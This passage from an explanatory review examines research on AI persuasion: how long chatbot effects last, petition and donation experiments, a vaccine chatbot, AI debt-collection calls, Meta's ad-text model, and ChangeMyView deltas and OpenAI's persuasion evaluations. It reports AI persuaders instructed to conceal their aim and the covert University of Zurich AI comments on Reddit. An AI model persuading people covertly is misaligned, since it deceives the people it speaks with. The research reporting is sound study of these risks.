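| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months (median 10) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

In the *Science* study, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that a chatbot's effect on belief in conspiracy theories had not faded at all after two months. A fact that undermines a specific belief may be harder to forget than a general case for a policy.

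The most obvious reason the shares differ is that ten months is much longer than five weeks. But effects don't seem to fade at a constant rate. If the chatbot's effect in the immigration study had kept shrinking to 57% of its size every five weeks, less than 1% would have been left after ten months, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found 14% left in their study. Persuasion may fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. Baum and colleagues cite earlier research with the same pattern, in which effects fell by about half over ten days and then held steady for up to a month. The comparison is inconclusive because the studies covered different issues in different countries, and their margins of error are wide enough to allow for a constant rate.

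The researchers also calculated the shares differently. Chen and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups at both points in time. The 34% from Lin and colleagues instead describes how much of their own change individuals kept. For example, someone who moved from 40 to 50 during the conversation and was at 43.4 a month later kept 34% of the change. Lin and colleagues estimated this share across all participants with a regression that adjusted for where each person started.

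Lin and colleagues chose this method because a small effect that has shrunk is hard to detect by comparing groups. In computer simulations, the method detected lasting effects 85% of the time, compared with 41% for the group comparison. However, it gives up some of the protection of random assignment. A voter who was already warming to Harris might rate her higher straight after the chat and again a month later, and the method would count this as lasting persuasion. They consider this very unlikely because only about eight minutes of conversation separated the first two ratings.

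When they did compare the groups directly, about 26% of the original difference in candidate preference remained, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The estimates for vote choice were also imprecise. At the follow-up, the gap in the share choosing Harris was 3.0 points, almost the same as the original 3.1, while the gap for Trump had fallen from 2.2 points to nearly zero. This contrast is probably due to chance, since it's hard to see why the effect of arguments for Harris would last while the effect of arguments for Trump vanished.

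The share of the effect that lasted is also subject to chance in the other studies, because each share is one uncertain number divided by another. The margin of error around the AI's 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so between 3% and 26% of the effect could have lasted. The same calculation for Chen and colleagues' chatbot gives about 40% to 75%.

Baum and colleagues show that the share of an effect remaining after a week can be erratic. They tested short articles and video clips from partisan news channels on whether the government should break up big technology companies. Right after watching a clip from MSNBC, a left-leaning channel, people wanted to break up 0.49 more companies on average, and a week later the difference was 0.23. An MSNBC article had an effect of 0.17 at first and 0.24 a week later, so its effect appeared to grow. An article from Fox News, a right-leaning channel, had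 lost nearly all its effect a week later.

The people who answer a follow-up may also differ from those who don't. About 84% of participants returned in the American election study, 69% in the expert study and 66% in the immigration study. To check how much this could matter, Lin and colleagues assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original opinion, which lowered the share remaining from 34% to 25%.

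How quickly persuasion fades probably also depends on the topic. A follow-up survey measures the combined effect of forgetting and competing messages, because participants keep encountering other messages in the meantime. Americans who talked about Trump or Harris went back to a presidential campaign, while people who talked about in-state tuition may not have heard the subject mentioned again for five weeks. Baum and colleagues note that persuasion may be especially short-lived when people are likely to encounter conflicting information in everyday life. The measured effect can also shrink if the control group later hears the same arguments elsewhere.

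The share of an effect that lasts can also look low because the first measurement was too high. If 3 of the initial 12.9 points came from participants being agreeable and could not have lasted, the share of real persuasion that survived would be 19%, not 14%. The 1.9 points remaining at the end would be the same either way, and they matter more than the share for judging long-term influence.

AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points was still larger than that of the human persuaders, which was no longer detectable, but its lead had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect AI's effects to fade faster, because its long, rapid replies give people less chance to think of objections, and opinions formed without much scrutiny tend not to last. They found no sign of faster fading, but the human effect was by then so small and uncertain that the study can't show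 that AI's effects last longer either. They also hadn't planned the follow-up in advance, unlike the main experiments.

A campaign that wants votes would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before people vote. At the participation rate of the unpaid Meta campaign, a lasting effect of 1.9 points per conversation would average less than 0.01 points per person targeted.

### Repeated conversations

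Frequent contact could make up for fading. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 4 of those points remain when they have the next one a month later. If each conversation adds another 10, the effect right after each one will be 10, then 14, then 15.6, and it will level off just below 17. If repetition only restores the original effect, it will return to 10 each time. Even then, after ten months this person would be between 4 and 10 points from where they began, much further than the participants in the expert study, who mostly had one conversation on each issue.

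Baum and colleagues tested whether the effects of partisan news accumulate with repeated exposure. Some participants read a Fox or MSNBC article about legalising marijuana in each of two weekly surveys, while others read about grocery shopping in the first week and politics only in the second. They found no reliable evidence that two articles persuaded people more than one did, but they couldn't rule out a large difference because they had split 1,194 people among nine combinations of articles. For Fox, the effect of two articles could have been anywhere from nearly five times the effect of one in the wrong direction to nearly six times in the right direction.

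They then calculated how many people a proper test would need. If a second Fox article had as much effect as the first, detecting that effect would take 33,083 people with all nine combinations, or 11,028 with only the three needed to study Fox. They think a second dose probably has less effect than the first, so a test would need even more people. They conclude that experiments of this size are too large for most researchers to run. The earlier studies they review had conflicting results. One found that a second exposure added something, though less than the first, and another found that it added nothing.

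*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) doesn't resolve this either. In the study, 770 Italians each discussed the same topic with the same LLM once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

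People who began with high confidence in their arguments mostly kept it through all four weeks, although many reported that the conversations had changed their views somewhat. Those who trusted language models more reported more change. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that participants could feel influenced without giving up their original position.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much people would have changed without the chatbot. It also didn't measure opinions on the topic before and after each conversation, and people can change their view while still thinking their old arguments were good. The chat page offered participants ready-made replies that questioned the model, such as one telling it that it was incorrect, which may have taught them to resist. Of the 2,545 people the researchers invited, 814 completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have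 been unusually interested or patient. The study is reasonable evidence that four ordinary conversations don't transform most people's convictions, but the claim in its title that models can persuade "only" susceptible people goes well beyond that evidence.

A proper test would be much easier with chatbots than with news articles, because chatbots have larger effects. The Fox article moved opinion by 0.14 standard deviations. The AI in the expert study moved it about three times as much, assuming a standard deviation of around 30 points. The required sample size falls with the square of the effect, so roughly 1,200 people should be enough to detect the effect of a second conversation that adds as much as the first. If it adds half as much, the test would need about 4,900. At Prolific's prices, two conversations with each of those 4,900 people would cost around $23,000, before allowing for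 dropouts.

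## From stated opinions to actions

Campaigns want votes, charities want money, and clinics want people to turn up for their vaccinations, so opinion scores are useful to them mainly as forecasts of what people will do. If the chatbots that change opinions most also get the most people to act, cheap opinion surveys can replace many of the expensive tests of behavior. The best direct evidence suggests that the surveys can't do this, but it rests on only 23 data points.

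### Real petitions and small donations

In April 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published petition experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant received one of eight real petitions at random, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of mother pigs. An AI then spent about seven minutes trying to get them to sign, under instructions not to reveal that aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation behind it on seven-point scales.

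In the first experiment, which had 8,000 participants in September 2025, the AI raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. Participants also had a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had discussed the petition gave about 8p more of it to the organisation. When offered the chance to send the money they had raised to a different charity, they were 11.3 points more likely to stay with the original one. The AI had much less effect on tedious work. Participants could earn money for the organisation by clicking up to 100 times, and the conversation added only 2.3 clicks. Without the petition on child poverty, this effect was not detectable.

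The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and used newer models, with instructions designed to get people to act. The AI raised petition signing by 19.7 points and made people 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation. The models, instructions and some of the petitions had changed, so the higher figure doesn't show that newer models are better at getting people to sign.

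The effect on opinion in the second experiment was small, at 0.15 standard deviations for support of the petition. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of about 30 points, that would be 4 or 5 points, compared with 13.9 points in the expert study. Judged by the opinion results alone, this AI would have seemed a fairly weak persuader.

The control group had talked about topics such as recycling or artificial sweeteners before deciding whether to sign. Some of the effect on signing may therefore come from learning what the petition was about, which people could also have done from a good leaflet. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised studies of petition signing and found that the effects in their own experiments were comparable to those of human canvassing and direct messages, and often larger. But those studies varied a lot, and nobody in the petition experiments read a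 leaflet or met a canvasser.

### How much 23 data points can show

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that moved opinion most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, made by combining five models with three sets of instructions. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

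With so few points, a correlation is very imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95% range of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Pooling the two narrows the range to roughly −0.37 to 0.51. These results are good evidence against a close match between opinion and action, but they don't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

Chance errors in the individual estimates also pull a correlation towards zero. Each version in the first experiment had only about 430 participants, so its estimated effect on signing could easily be off by 4 points. In the second experiment, the effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. The researchers' test for differences between the strategies implies that about a third of this variation was noise, so the real differences were small and hard to rank.

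Direct comparisons between strategies are simpler and more convincing than a correlation between a handful of averages, because they use hundreds or thousands of people on each side. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue had changed opinions most in the *Science* study. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions. But it raised signing by 12 points, while the mixture raised it by 13. In the second, supplying facts was among the best strategies for changing opinion but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose among all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

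Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fit the same pattern. The versions that participants said taught them more also changed their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. For signing, the correlations were −0.15 and −0.16. So the same small sets of conditions were enough to show a strong relationship when the outcome was opinion.

The correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than anybody else. Suppose one chatbot moves opinion by 12 points and another by 4, but both persuade 15 extra people in every hundred to sign. The first has a larger effect on opinion, but the two are equally effective at gaining signatures. Within each group, the new signers might still be the people who had warmed to the cause.

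The differences between versions, however, are what matter to anyone using surveys to compare models or find the most dangerous instructions. The link between the number of claims and persuasion in the British opinion experiments may be of little help in understanding how to get people to act.

### Changing minds and getting supporters to act

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, and the effects on action among people who did. Political scientists call the first persuasion and the second mobilisation. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, but they checked whether the pattern arose because supporters were already near the top of the opinion scale, and concluded that it did not.

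The pattern makes sense if people sign things only when their support is fairly strong. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale has changed their mind a good deal but still has no reason to give an organisation their email address, while someone who was already at 6 may need only a little encouragement.

An opinion survey can therefore miss mobilisation entirely. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters in the library town favour the tax. One chatbot turns 50 opponents into lukewarm supporters, none of whom does anything about it. That is a 5-point effect in an opinion survey and no effect in signatures. Another chatbot changes nobody's mind but gets 120 existing supporters to sign a petition they would otherwise have ignored. That raises the share of voters who sign by 12 points, but the survey shows no effect.

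The same could happen in an election if a chatbot got one party's supporters to vote without changing anyone's preferences. But getting people to vote can be hard. Voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, and it has to be done at a set time. The $8.9 million advertising programme of 2020 changed turnout by less than half a percentage point among either party's supporters.

### AI against professional fundraisers

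In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a donation experiment with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose canvassers had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade Prolific participants to give some of a £1 bonus to the same charity. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. The experiment included 2,888 participants, and a typical conversation lasted ten minutes.

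Compared with participants who had a neutral chat, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The share of people who donated anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors also gave more on average. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The 14.7p difference is a safer summary than that ratio, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5p to 11.6p.

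The fundraising was also unusual because the canvassers had to type, as in the opinion experiments, and the donors were giving away money they had only just received. At £12 an hour, ten minutes of a participant's time costs £2, so no charity would pay for such conversations to gain 21p. The result would matter commercially if people came to the chat unpaid, or if the AI could persuade them to set up a monthly donation, which the researchers didn't test.

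About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI group gave 1.4p more than the canvasser group, but the margin of error ran from 2.2p less to 5.0p more. They hadn't planned this follow-up, or the one on opinions, in advance.

Fading effects matter less for actions than for opinions, though. A charity keeps the first donation even if the donor later forgets the conversation, and a vote still counts if the voter regrets it a week later. But the follow-up casts doubt on whether one conversation turns people into habitual donors.

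### Advice people say they followed

Studies that measure donations or petition signatures usually record one action right after the conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, looked at what people did in the following weeks. They recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population, and most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

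Even among people who described very serious problems, 62% said they had followed the model's advice. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the overall share from 73.6% to 77.7%, a small gain like the one from tailoring political arguments.

These percentages don't show how far the AI changed behaviour. Both groups received advice, but about different things, so the 16-point gap compares someone told to see a physiotherapist with someone told to try a new walking route. Because much advice on health or work recommends things people already meant to do, the researchers would also have needed to know how many people with bad backs saw a physiotherapist without being told to. The participants also reported their own behaviour, and may have wanted to look as though they had made good use of the conversation.

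The study shows how willing people are to take an assistant's suggestions on subjects they have chosen themselves, but it gives no reason to think the advice did them much good. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who chatted about hobbies, and Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in well-being between the groups at follow-up.

### Trials with parents, borrowers and advertisers

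Trials outside surveys can measure whether people take actions they would have had to decide on anyway. Three large trials tested very different uses of AI. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked with Chinese schools to test a chatbot about the HPV vaccine, which protects against most cervical cancer (*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*). Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to people who had fallen behind on loans from a Chinese online lender (*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*). Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that Meta gives its advertisers (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

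| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, 2,671 parents | Two weeks with a chatbot, or the usual local promotion of the vaccine | Daughter vaccinated or booked in | 7.1% against 1.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, larger debts | AI calls until the fifth day, then people, or people throughout | Share of the overdue money collected | AI 12 points lower on day 5, and 0.7 lower after a year |
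| Choi and colleagues, debts near $42 | AI calls only, or people from the sixth day at the latest | Share of the overdue money collected | AI 9 points lower after a month, and 5 lower after a year |
| Jiang and colleagues, 34,849 advertisers | A newer AI writing tool, or an older one | Clicks per viewing of an advertisement | 6.7% higher with the newer tool |

### A chatbot for parents

Hou and colleagues ran a cluster-randomised trial, randomly assigning 180 school classes rather than individual parents. This reduces the chance that parents in the control group hear about the chatbot from others in the same class. The chatbot used GPT-4 with a database of official health information, and parents could ask it anything. Every four days, coordinators sent parents a reminder with a link to it.

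At least 81% of the parents in the chatbot group used the chatbot, compared with the 0.4% of accounts that answered an unpaid political advertisement. The parents had a good reason to be interested, and teachers had recruited them. With participation that high, the effect was 5.3 points per person targeted, although the typical session lasted under three minutes.

Most of that effect consists of appointments. In the chatbot group, 75 parents reported a booking and 17 had their daughters vaccinated, compared with 24 and 1 in the control group. The researchers checked the vaccinations against official records, but they had no shared booking system to check the appointments against. The version of the vaccine that parents preferred was scarce, often with a wait of six months or more, so some bookings may never have led to vaccinations. The control group also got no reminders about a chatbot,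 and regular messages about the vaccine could have prompted some bookings without AI.

The percentages also leave out 633 of the 3,304 parents in the original groups, because their follow-up answers were missing, invalid or impossible to match. Even if none of these parents had booked, the booking rates would be 5.7% and 1.5%, so the main finding would still hold.

In the trial, the chatbot seems to have prompted action without changing opinions. The share of parents willing to vaccinate their daughters fell slightly in both groups, by 3.4 points with the chatbot and 4.1 without it, and confidence in the vaccine didn't rise detectably more with the chatbot. Nearly three-quarters of parents were already willing at the start. The chatbot could tell them about safety, prices and how to book, which may have been enough to turn a vague intention into an appointment.

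But the margin of error on willingness is wide enough to include a gain of about 5 points, nearly the same as the effect on bookings and vaccinations, so the trial can't establish that opinions did not change. It does show that a researcher who had measured only willingness and confidence would have reported no detectable effect and missed the extra bookings.

### Promises to a machine

In the study by Choi and colleagues, a lender randomly selected a tenth of its larger cases involving borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. AI callers handled half of these cases for the first few days, while people handled the other half from the beginning. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers had, with later payments counted as worth slightly less. Human callers then took over the AI's cases and nearly closed the gap.

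For very small debts, the researchers used the lender's existing rule, which left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers indefinitely and moved larger ones to human callers by the sixth day. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so comparing debts just below and just above the limit is close to a randomized experiment. Most borrowers just above the limit also got AI calls in the first few days, so the long-term comparison is between AI callers alone and AI callers followed by people.

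These calls show both what each borrower said they would do and what they then did, often within hours. On the first day of calls, borrowers who answered the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those who answered a person. Among those who promised, borrowers who had spoken to a person were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who had spoken to the AI. Borrowers chose whether to promise, so these two groups may have differed in other ways, and the AI sometimes recorded a promise that nobody had made. Even so, counting only promises would have understated the human callers' advantage.

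Some of that advantage came less from conversation than from calling practices. Human callers phoned more often, and until the lender changed its policy in April 2022, they also phoned borrowers' parents and colleagues much more than the AI did in the early days. After the change, neither phoned these contacts before the fifth day, but the AI still collected 9.4 points less over the first few days.

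The AI calls also had a small, lasting effect. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 0.7 percentage points less of the original debt. They were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. First calls from people were less effective at weekends too, but that shortfall disappeared within days. Choi and colleagues suggest that a call from a machine may do some unique damage, but they acknowledge that they had no equally ineffective human callers for comparison.

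This is weak evidence about current chatbots. The calls date from 2021 and 2022, when the AI sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from scripts in an obviously synthetic voice. A 2026 model would handle an unexpected excuse much better, but it is less clear whether people would feel more bound by a promise to it. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they announced at the start that they were machines. In the text chats about immigration, claiming to be human made no detectable difference, so the effect of knowing that the other side is a machine may depend on whether it is making an argument or asking for money.

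### What Meta's trial measured

Meta's tool suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Jiang and colleagues at the company trained a model on pairs of old advertisements that differed only in their wording, rewarding it for writing text like the version with more clicks. For ten weeks in 2024, they gave a random half of the advertisers the new model and the other half an earlier one that imitated good advertisements.

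The 6.7% gain is relative, so a click rate of 3% would rise to 3.2%. The p-value of 0.03 implies a wide margin of error, from about 1% to 13%. Because both groups had AI help, the trial can't show whether AI writes better advertisements than people do. The researchers treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to measure as precisely.

Random assignment makes this a fair test of giving advertisers one tool or the other, but it does not isolate the effect of the wording. Advertisers with the new tool also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from the system having more versions to choose from, or from it finding a more receptive audience for each one.

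### When an algorithm chooses the audience

An advertising platform earns more when people respond, so it tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. Two advertisements in the same test can therefore reach quite different people, even when the advertiser has asked for the same audience and the platform has split that audience at random.

Suppose the library campaign tests two advertisements on two random groups. In both groups, half the people click on 4% of the advertisements they see and half click on 1%, regardless of the wording. The software predicts that the first advertisement will appeal to the frequent clickers, so it shows it to 8,000 of them and 2,000 of the others. It shows the second to 2,000 frequent clickers and 8,000 of the others. The first gets 340 clicks from 10,000 people and the second gets 160. The campaign will conclude that the first advertisement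 is about twice as persuasive, even though the wording had no effect.

The same problem affected a well-known study of advertising matched to personality. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues used Facebook to show advertisements for beauty products and game apps to more than 3.5 million people. They picked audiences whose "likes" suggested a personality trait, such as being outgoing, and showed them advertisements that either matched that trait or didn't. Matching advertisements got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

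Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* (2018) that the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to advertisements. Facebook's software chose which people in each audience saw each advertisement. If it showed the lively advertisement to the outgoing people who were most likely to buy make-up anyway, some sales would be wrongly attributed to matching the advertisement to their personality.

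Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their reply has some support, because each advertisement did better with the audience it matched, which wouldn't happen if one advertisement had got the better viewers everywhere. But the software could choose viewers separately for each combination of advertisement and audience, so this pattern doesn't rule out the explanation. The study is reasonable evidence that an advertiser using Facebook in this way may get more sales. It is much weaker evidence that matching a message to someone's personality makes that person easier to persuade, and the tiny benefit of tailoring in the *Science* study is another reason for caution.

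AI makes the problem more important, because a model can write hundreds of versions of an advertisement and learn from the clicks on each. Meta's training pairs kept the image and the advertiser's targeting the same, but different kinds of people may still have seen the two texts. A model trained on such data could learn partly which wording persuades people and partly which wording the delivery software shows to people who click a lot. Both are useful to an advertiser, but researchers measuring how persuasive AI has become need to isolate the wording's effect on the same kinds of people.

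Researchers can fix this by randomising people and measuring the effect per person targeted, as Aggarwal and colleagues did with turnout in their two-million-person study of the 2020 advertising programme. This works only for outcomes that researchers can observe whether or not a person clicks.

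## Deltas on ChangeMyView as a measure of persuasion

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, unpaid users publicly say when someone has changed their mind. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. According to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), the poster must give their reasons in at least 500 characters and accept that the view may be flawed. Posters must also reply to challengers within three hours, according to the encyclopedia entry on the forum, *r/changemyview*. Direct replies to the post must challenge or question some part of the view, but comments further down may agree with it.

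A poster whose view changes should reply to the comment that changed it with a delta (Δ) and explain what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and updates a leaderboard. According to forum guidance quoted in The Next Web (2019), other readers can award deltas too, but most researchers count only the original poster's.

The delta rate is the share of comments that receive a delta, and it is much lower than the share of posters who change their minds. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, found that roughly 30% of posters awarded a delta when their post had drawn at least ten replies. *I understand your perspective* (2026) counts 7,254 comments that received a delta out of 864,890 on social and political posts, a delta rate of 0.8%. A single post can attract dozens of comments, and most of them receive no delta even when the poster is persuaded.

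### What a delta records

A delta can mean less than a full change of mind. Chen and colleagues asked language models to predict which forum replies would win deltas, and told them to count either a total shift or a substantial adjustment. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes three cases that look the same in the data: full reversals, modifications of a view, and concessions, in which the poster grants a good point without really changing their mind.

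A delta can mark only a mild change of view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary of the covert University of Zurich experiment on the forum, includes an excerpt from a discussion about paying teachers more if their subject is in demand. One person gave a delta with thanks for raising factors they had ignored, but may still have favoured higher pay for physics teachers. A LessWrong post, *How to not earn a delta*, suggests that detailed posts may attract more deltas because they contain more minor points to concede.

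Some posters may award deltas mainly out of politeness, because a stranger has written several careful paragraphs in response to their request for help. The required explanation makes an empty thank-you harder to give, but it doesn't measure how much the poster's opinion changed. When the forum's founder, Kal Turnbull, launched a separate website in 2019, its users could also mark comments as "illuminating", Engadget (2019) reported. On Reddit, a poster who finds a comment illuminating but unconvincing can only award a delta or write an ordinary reply.

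Crediting the right comment is also difficult. The poster may award the delta several messages after the one that mattered, so *I understand your perspective* credits all of the winner's earlier comments in that thread. If two people make the same argument and the poster rewards only one of them, the other counts as a failure. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that researchers can't infer which chain of arguments worked unless the persuaded person tells them.

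Deltas also miss a lot of persuasion. Most people who read a thread never comment, and nobody knows how many of them changed their minds. A poster who is persuaded a week later may not go back to say so. If a poster awards a delta and then returns to the old view, the delta stays in the archive because nobody asks again. And if a clumsy argument makes a poster more certain of the original view, the archive shows no delta, just as it would if the argument had no effect.

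All these posters have also said that they are open to persuasion, which most targets of a political campaign have not. They choose the topic too, and may choose views they already doubt. A delta rate of 3% therefore can't be read as a 3-point persuasion effect. The rate also has no control group and counts small concessions the same as conversions.

### Comparing replies to the same post

Tan and colleagues turned the forum's archive into the standard dataset for studying deltas. It covers about 20,600 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, years before ChatGPT was released.

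Comparing all winning comments with all losing ones would mostly reveal which posters were easy to persuade. The researchers therefore matched each winning line of argument with a losing one under the same post. They chose the loser whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with the winner's, leaving out common words such as "the". Their measure was the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of distinct words in both replies ÷ number of distinct words in either reply

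If two replies use 40 and 50 distinct words and share 18 of them, they use 72 distinct words between them, so their similarity is 18 divided by 72, or 0.25. Matching replies this way holds the poster and the issue constant and keeps the arguments roughly alike. In one post, a user argued that drivers should choose their own speed. The losing commenter asked who would define recklessness and how courts would assign fault. The winning commenter described what would happen when a driver going 35 miles an hour met one going 65.

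The researchers built 3,456 such pairs and then tested their findings on 807 new ones. Picking the longer opening reply identified the winner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing each reply's wording with the original post's was right 65% of the time. Winning replies used more content words that the poster hadn't used, perhaps because they brought in new information. They also had more links and calmer language. When the researchers cut both replies in each pair to equal length, comparing their wording with the post's still identified the winner about 64% of the time, so length alone can't explain the method's accuracy.

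The longer replies and extra links fit the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that persuaders who supply more factual claims are more persuasive. But the length and links of these replies were not randomly assigned, and people who know a subject well may write more, cite more and also argue better. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* also found that the forum's top persuaders were more likely to provide outside evidence than equally active members who persuaded less.

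In threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Replying early also helped people commenting on the forum for the first time, so the advantage doesn't seem to come only from experienced members spotting new posts sooner. Later challengers may find that somebody has already made the best argument, or that the poster has stopped reading.

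A poster was more likely to award a delta when more people challenged their view, although each additional challenger made less difference than the one before. More challengers probably bring a wider range of arguments. Exchanges with one challenger succeeded more often than equally long exchanges with several, which suggests that joining someone else's argument didn't help.

Challengers who went back and forth with the poster a little were more likely to earn a delta, but long exchanges almost never succeeded. Only about one in 3,000 challengers who wrote five replies in an exchange with the poster earned a delta, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did. An exchange tends to end once a persuaded poster awards the delta, so the long ones are mostly those that were failing, and the low success rate doesn't show that a fifth reply drives people away. Paid participants in chatbot studies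 often complete six or seven rounds of conversation and do change their views.

Tan and colleagues also looked for signs of an open mind in the posts. Posters who wrote "I" and "me" were more likely to award a delta, while those who wrote "we" and "us" were less likely to. Posters who used calm language and more paragraphs were also more likely to change their minds. These signs are weak: given one post whose author was persuaded and one whose author wasn't, the researchers' best model would rank the first as more persuadable 54% of the time, and people in a pilot study did no better than chance. The posts therefore offer little help in adjusting for how persuadable each poster was. The researchers don't claim a causal explanation for any of their findings.

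### The same arguments with different delta rates

Timing and crowding can make one group of writers look much more persuasive than another even when their arguments are equally good. Suppose every reply is equally good and its chance of a delta depends only on when and where it appears. The numbers below are invented, but early replies have the threefold advantage that Tan and colleagues found.

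| Type of thread | Chance for each of the first two replies | Chance for each later reply | Deltas per 100 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, with 5 direct replies | 9% | 3% | 27 |
| Busy, with 25 direct replies | 6% | 2% | 58 |

In 100 quiet threads and 100 busy ones, people write 3,000 direct replies and win 85 deltas, a delta rate of 2.8%. If an AI account always posts one of the first two replies, its delta rate will be 9% in quiet threads and 6% in busy ones, or 7.5% overall. It will look more than two and a half times as persuasive as the average person even if its arguments are no better.

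Making the AI wait removes only part of this advantage. If it posts once in every thread at a random position, its delta rate will still be 3.9%, because half of its comments are in quiet threads, where each comment is more likely to earn a delta, while five-sixths of human comments are in busy ones. A fair comparison has to give each thread the same weight for both groups and compare replies posted at similar times.

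### OpenAI's test with forum posts

OpenAI used the forum differently, to test its models before release. For the *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report on its o1 model, OpenAI collected existing posts and human replies to them, and had its models reply to the same posts. Evaluators read each post with either a human or an AI reply and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings and calculated the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one.

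For o1 and three other models, that chance was around 80% to 90%, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th percentile. Based on these results and other tests, OpenAI rated o1 "medium" for persuasion. Its policy at the time allowed it to deploy only models rated medium or lower.

This test measured only how persuasive a reply seems to an onlooker, because the raters hadn't written the posts and had no view of their own at stake. Nobody awarded a delta to an AI. *I understand your perspective* has the same limit. It found that crowdworkers preferred AI-written counterarguments to human ones that had won deltas, but the posters whom the human replies had persuaded never saw the AI-written ones.

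The percentile also doesn't measure the size of the difference between AI and human replies. If every human reply scored 3 and every AI reply scored 4, the AI would be at the 100th percentile with an advantage of one point. The percentile depends on which human replies are used for comparison, since a random comment is much easier to beat than one that won a delta. OpenAI describes its baseline as "persuasive human responses" but doesn't define "persuasive".

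Still, the test avoided some of the forum's problems. Reply order and crowding couldn't affect the scores, and the AI replies didn't have to appear on Reddit. The test was a reasonable way to compare how well models write arguments, but a poor way to judge how dangerous they are.

OpenAI continued to test persuasion with human raters in early 2025. It ran two such tests for its *o3-mini System Card*, using a nearly finished version of the model, and judged that the results still held for the released one. That April, the company removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its safety framework. It said it would instead limit the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. The ChangeMyView score therefore no longer contributed to a risk rating, and there was no threshold at which it could delay a release. The policy change isn't evidence that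 newer models are less persuasive, and the later experiments with human participants suggest they aren't.

### AI-written comments among the human ones

ChangeMyView comments are only useful as a human baseline if humans wrote them. The forum bans AI-generated comments, as the Zurich researchers acknowledged in a note quoted by Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The ban gives anyone who uses a chatbot there a reason to hide it, so researchers have to rely on software that estimates whether a text looks machine-written.

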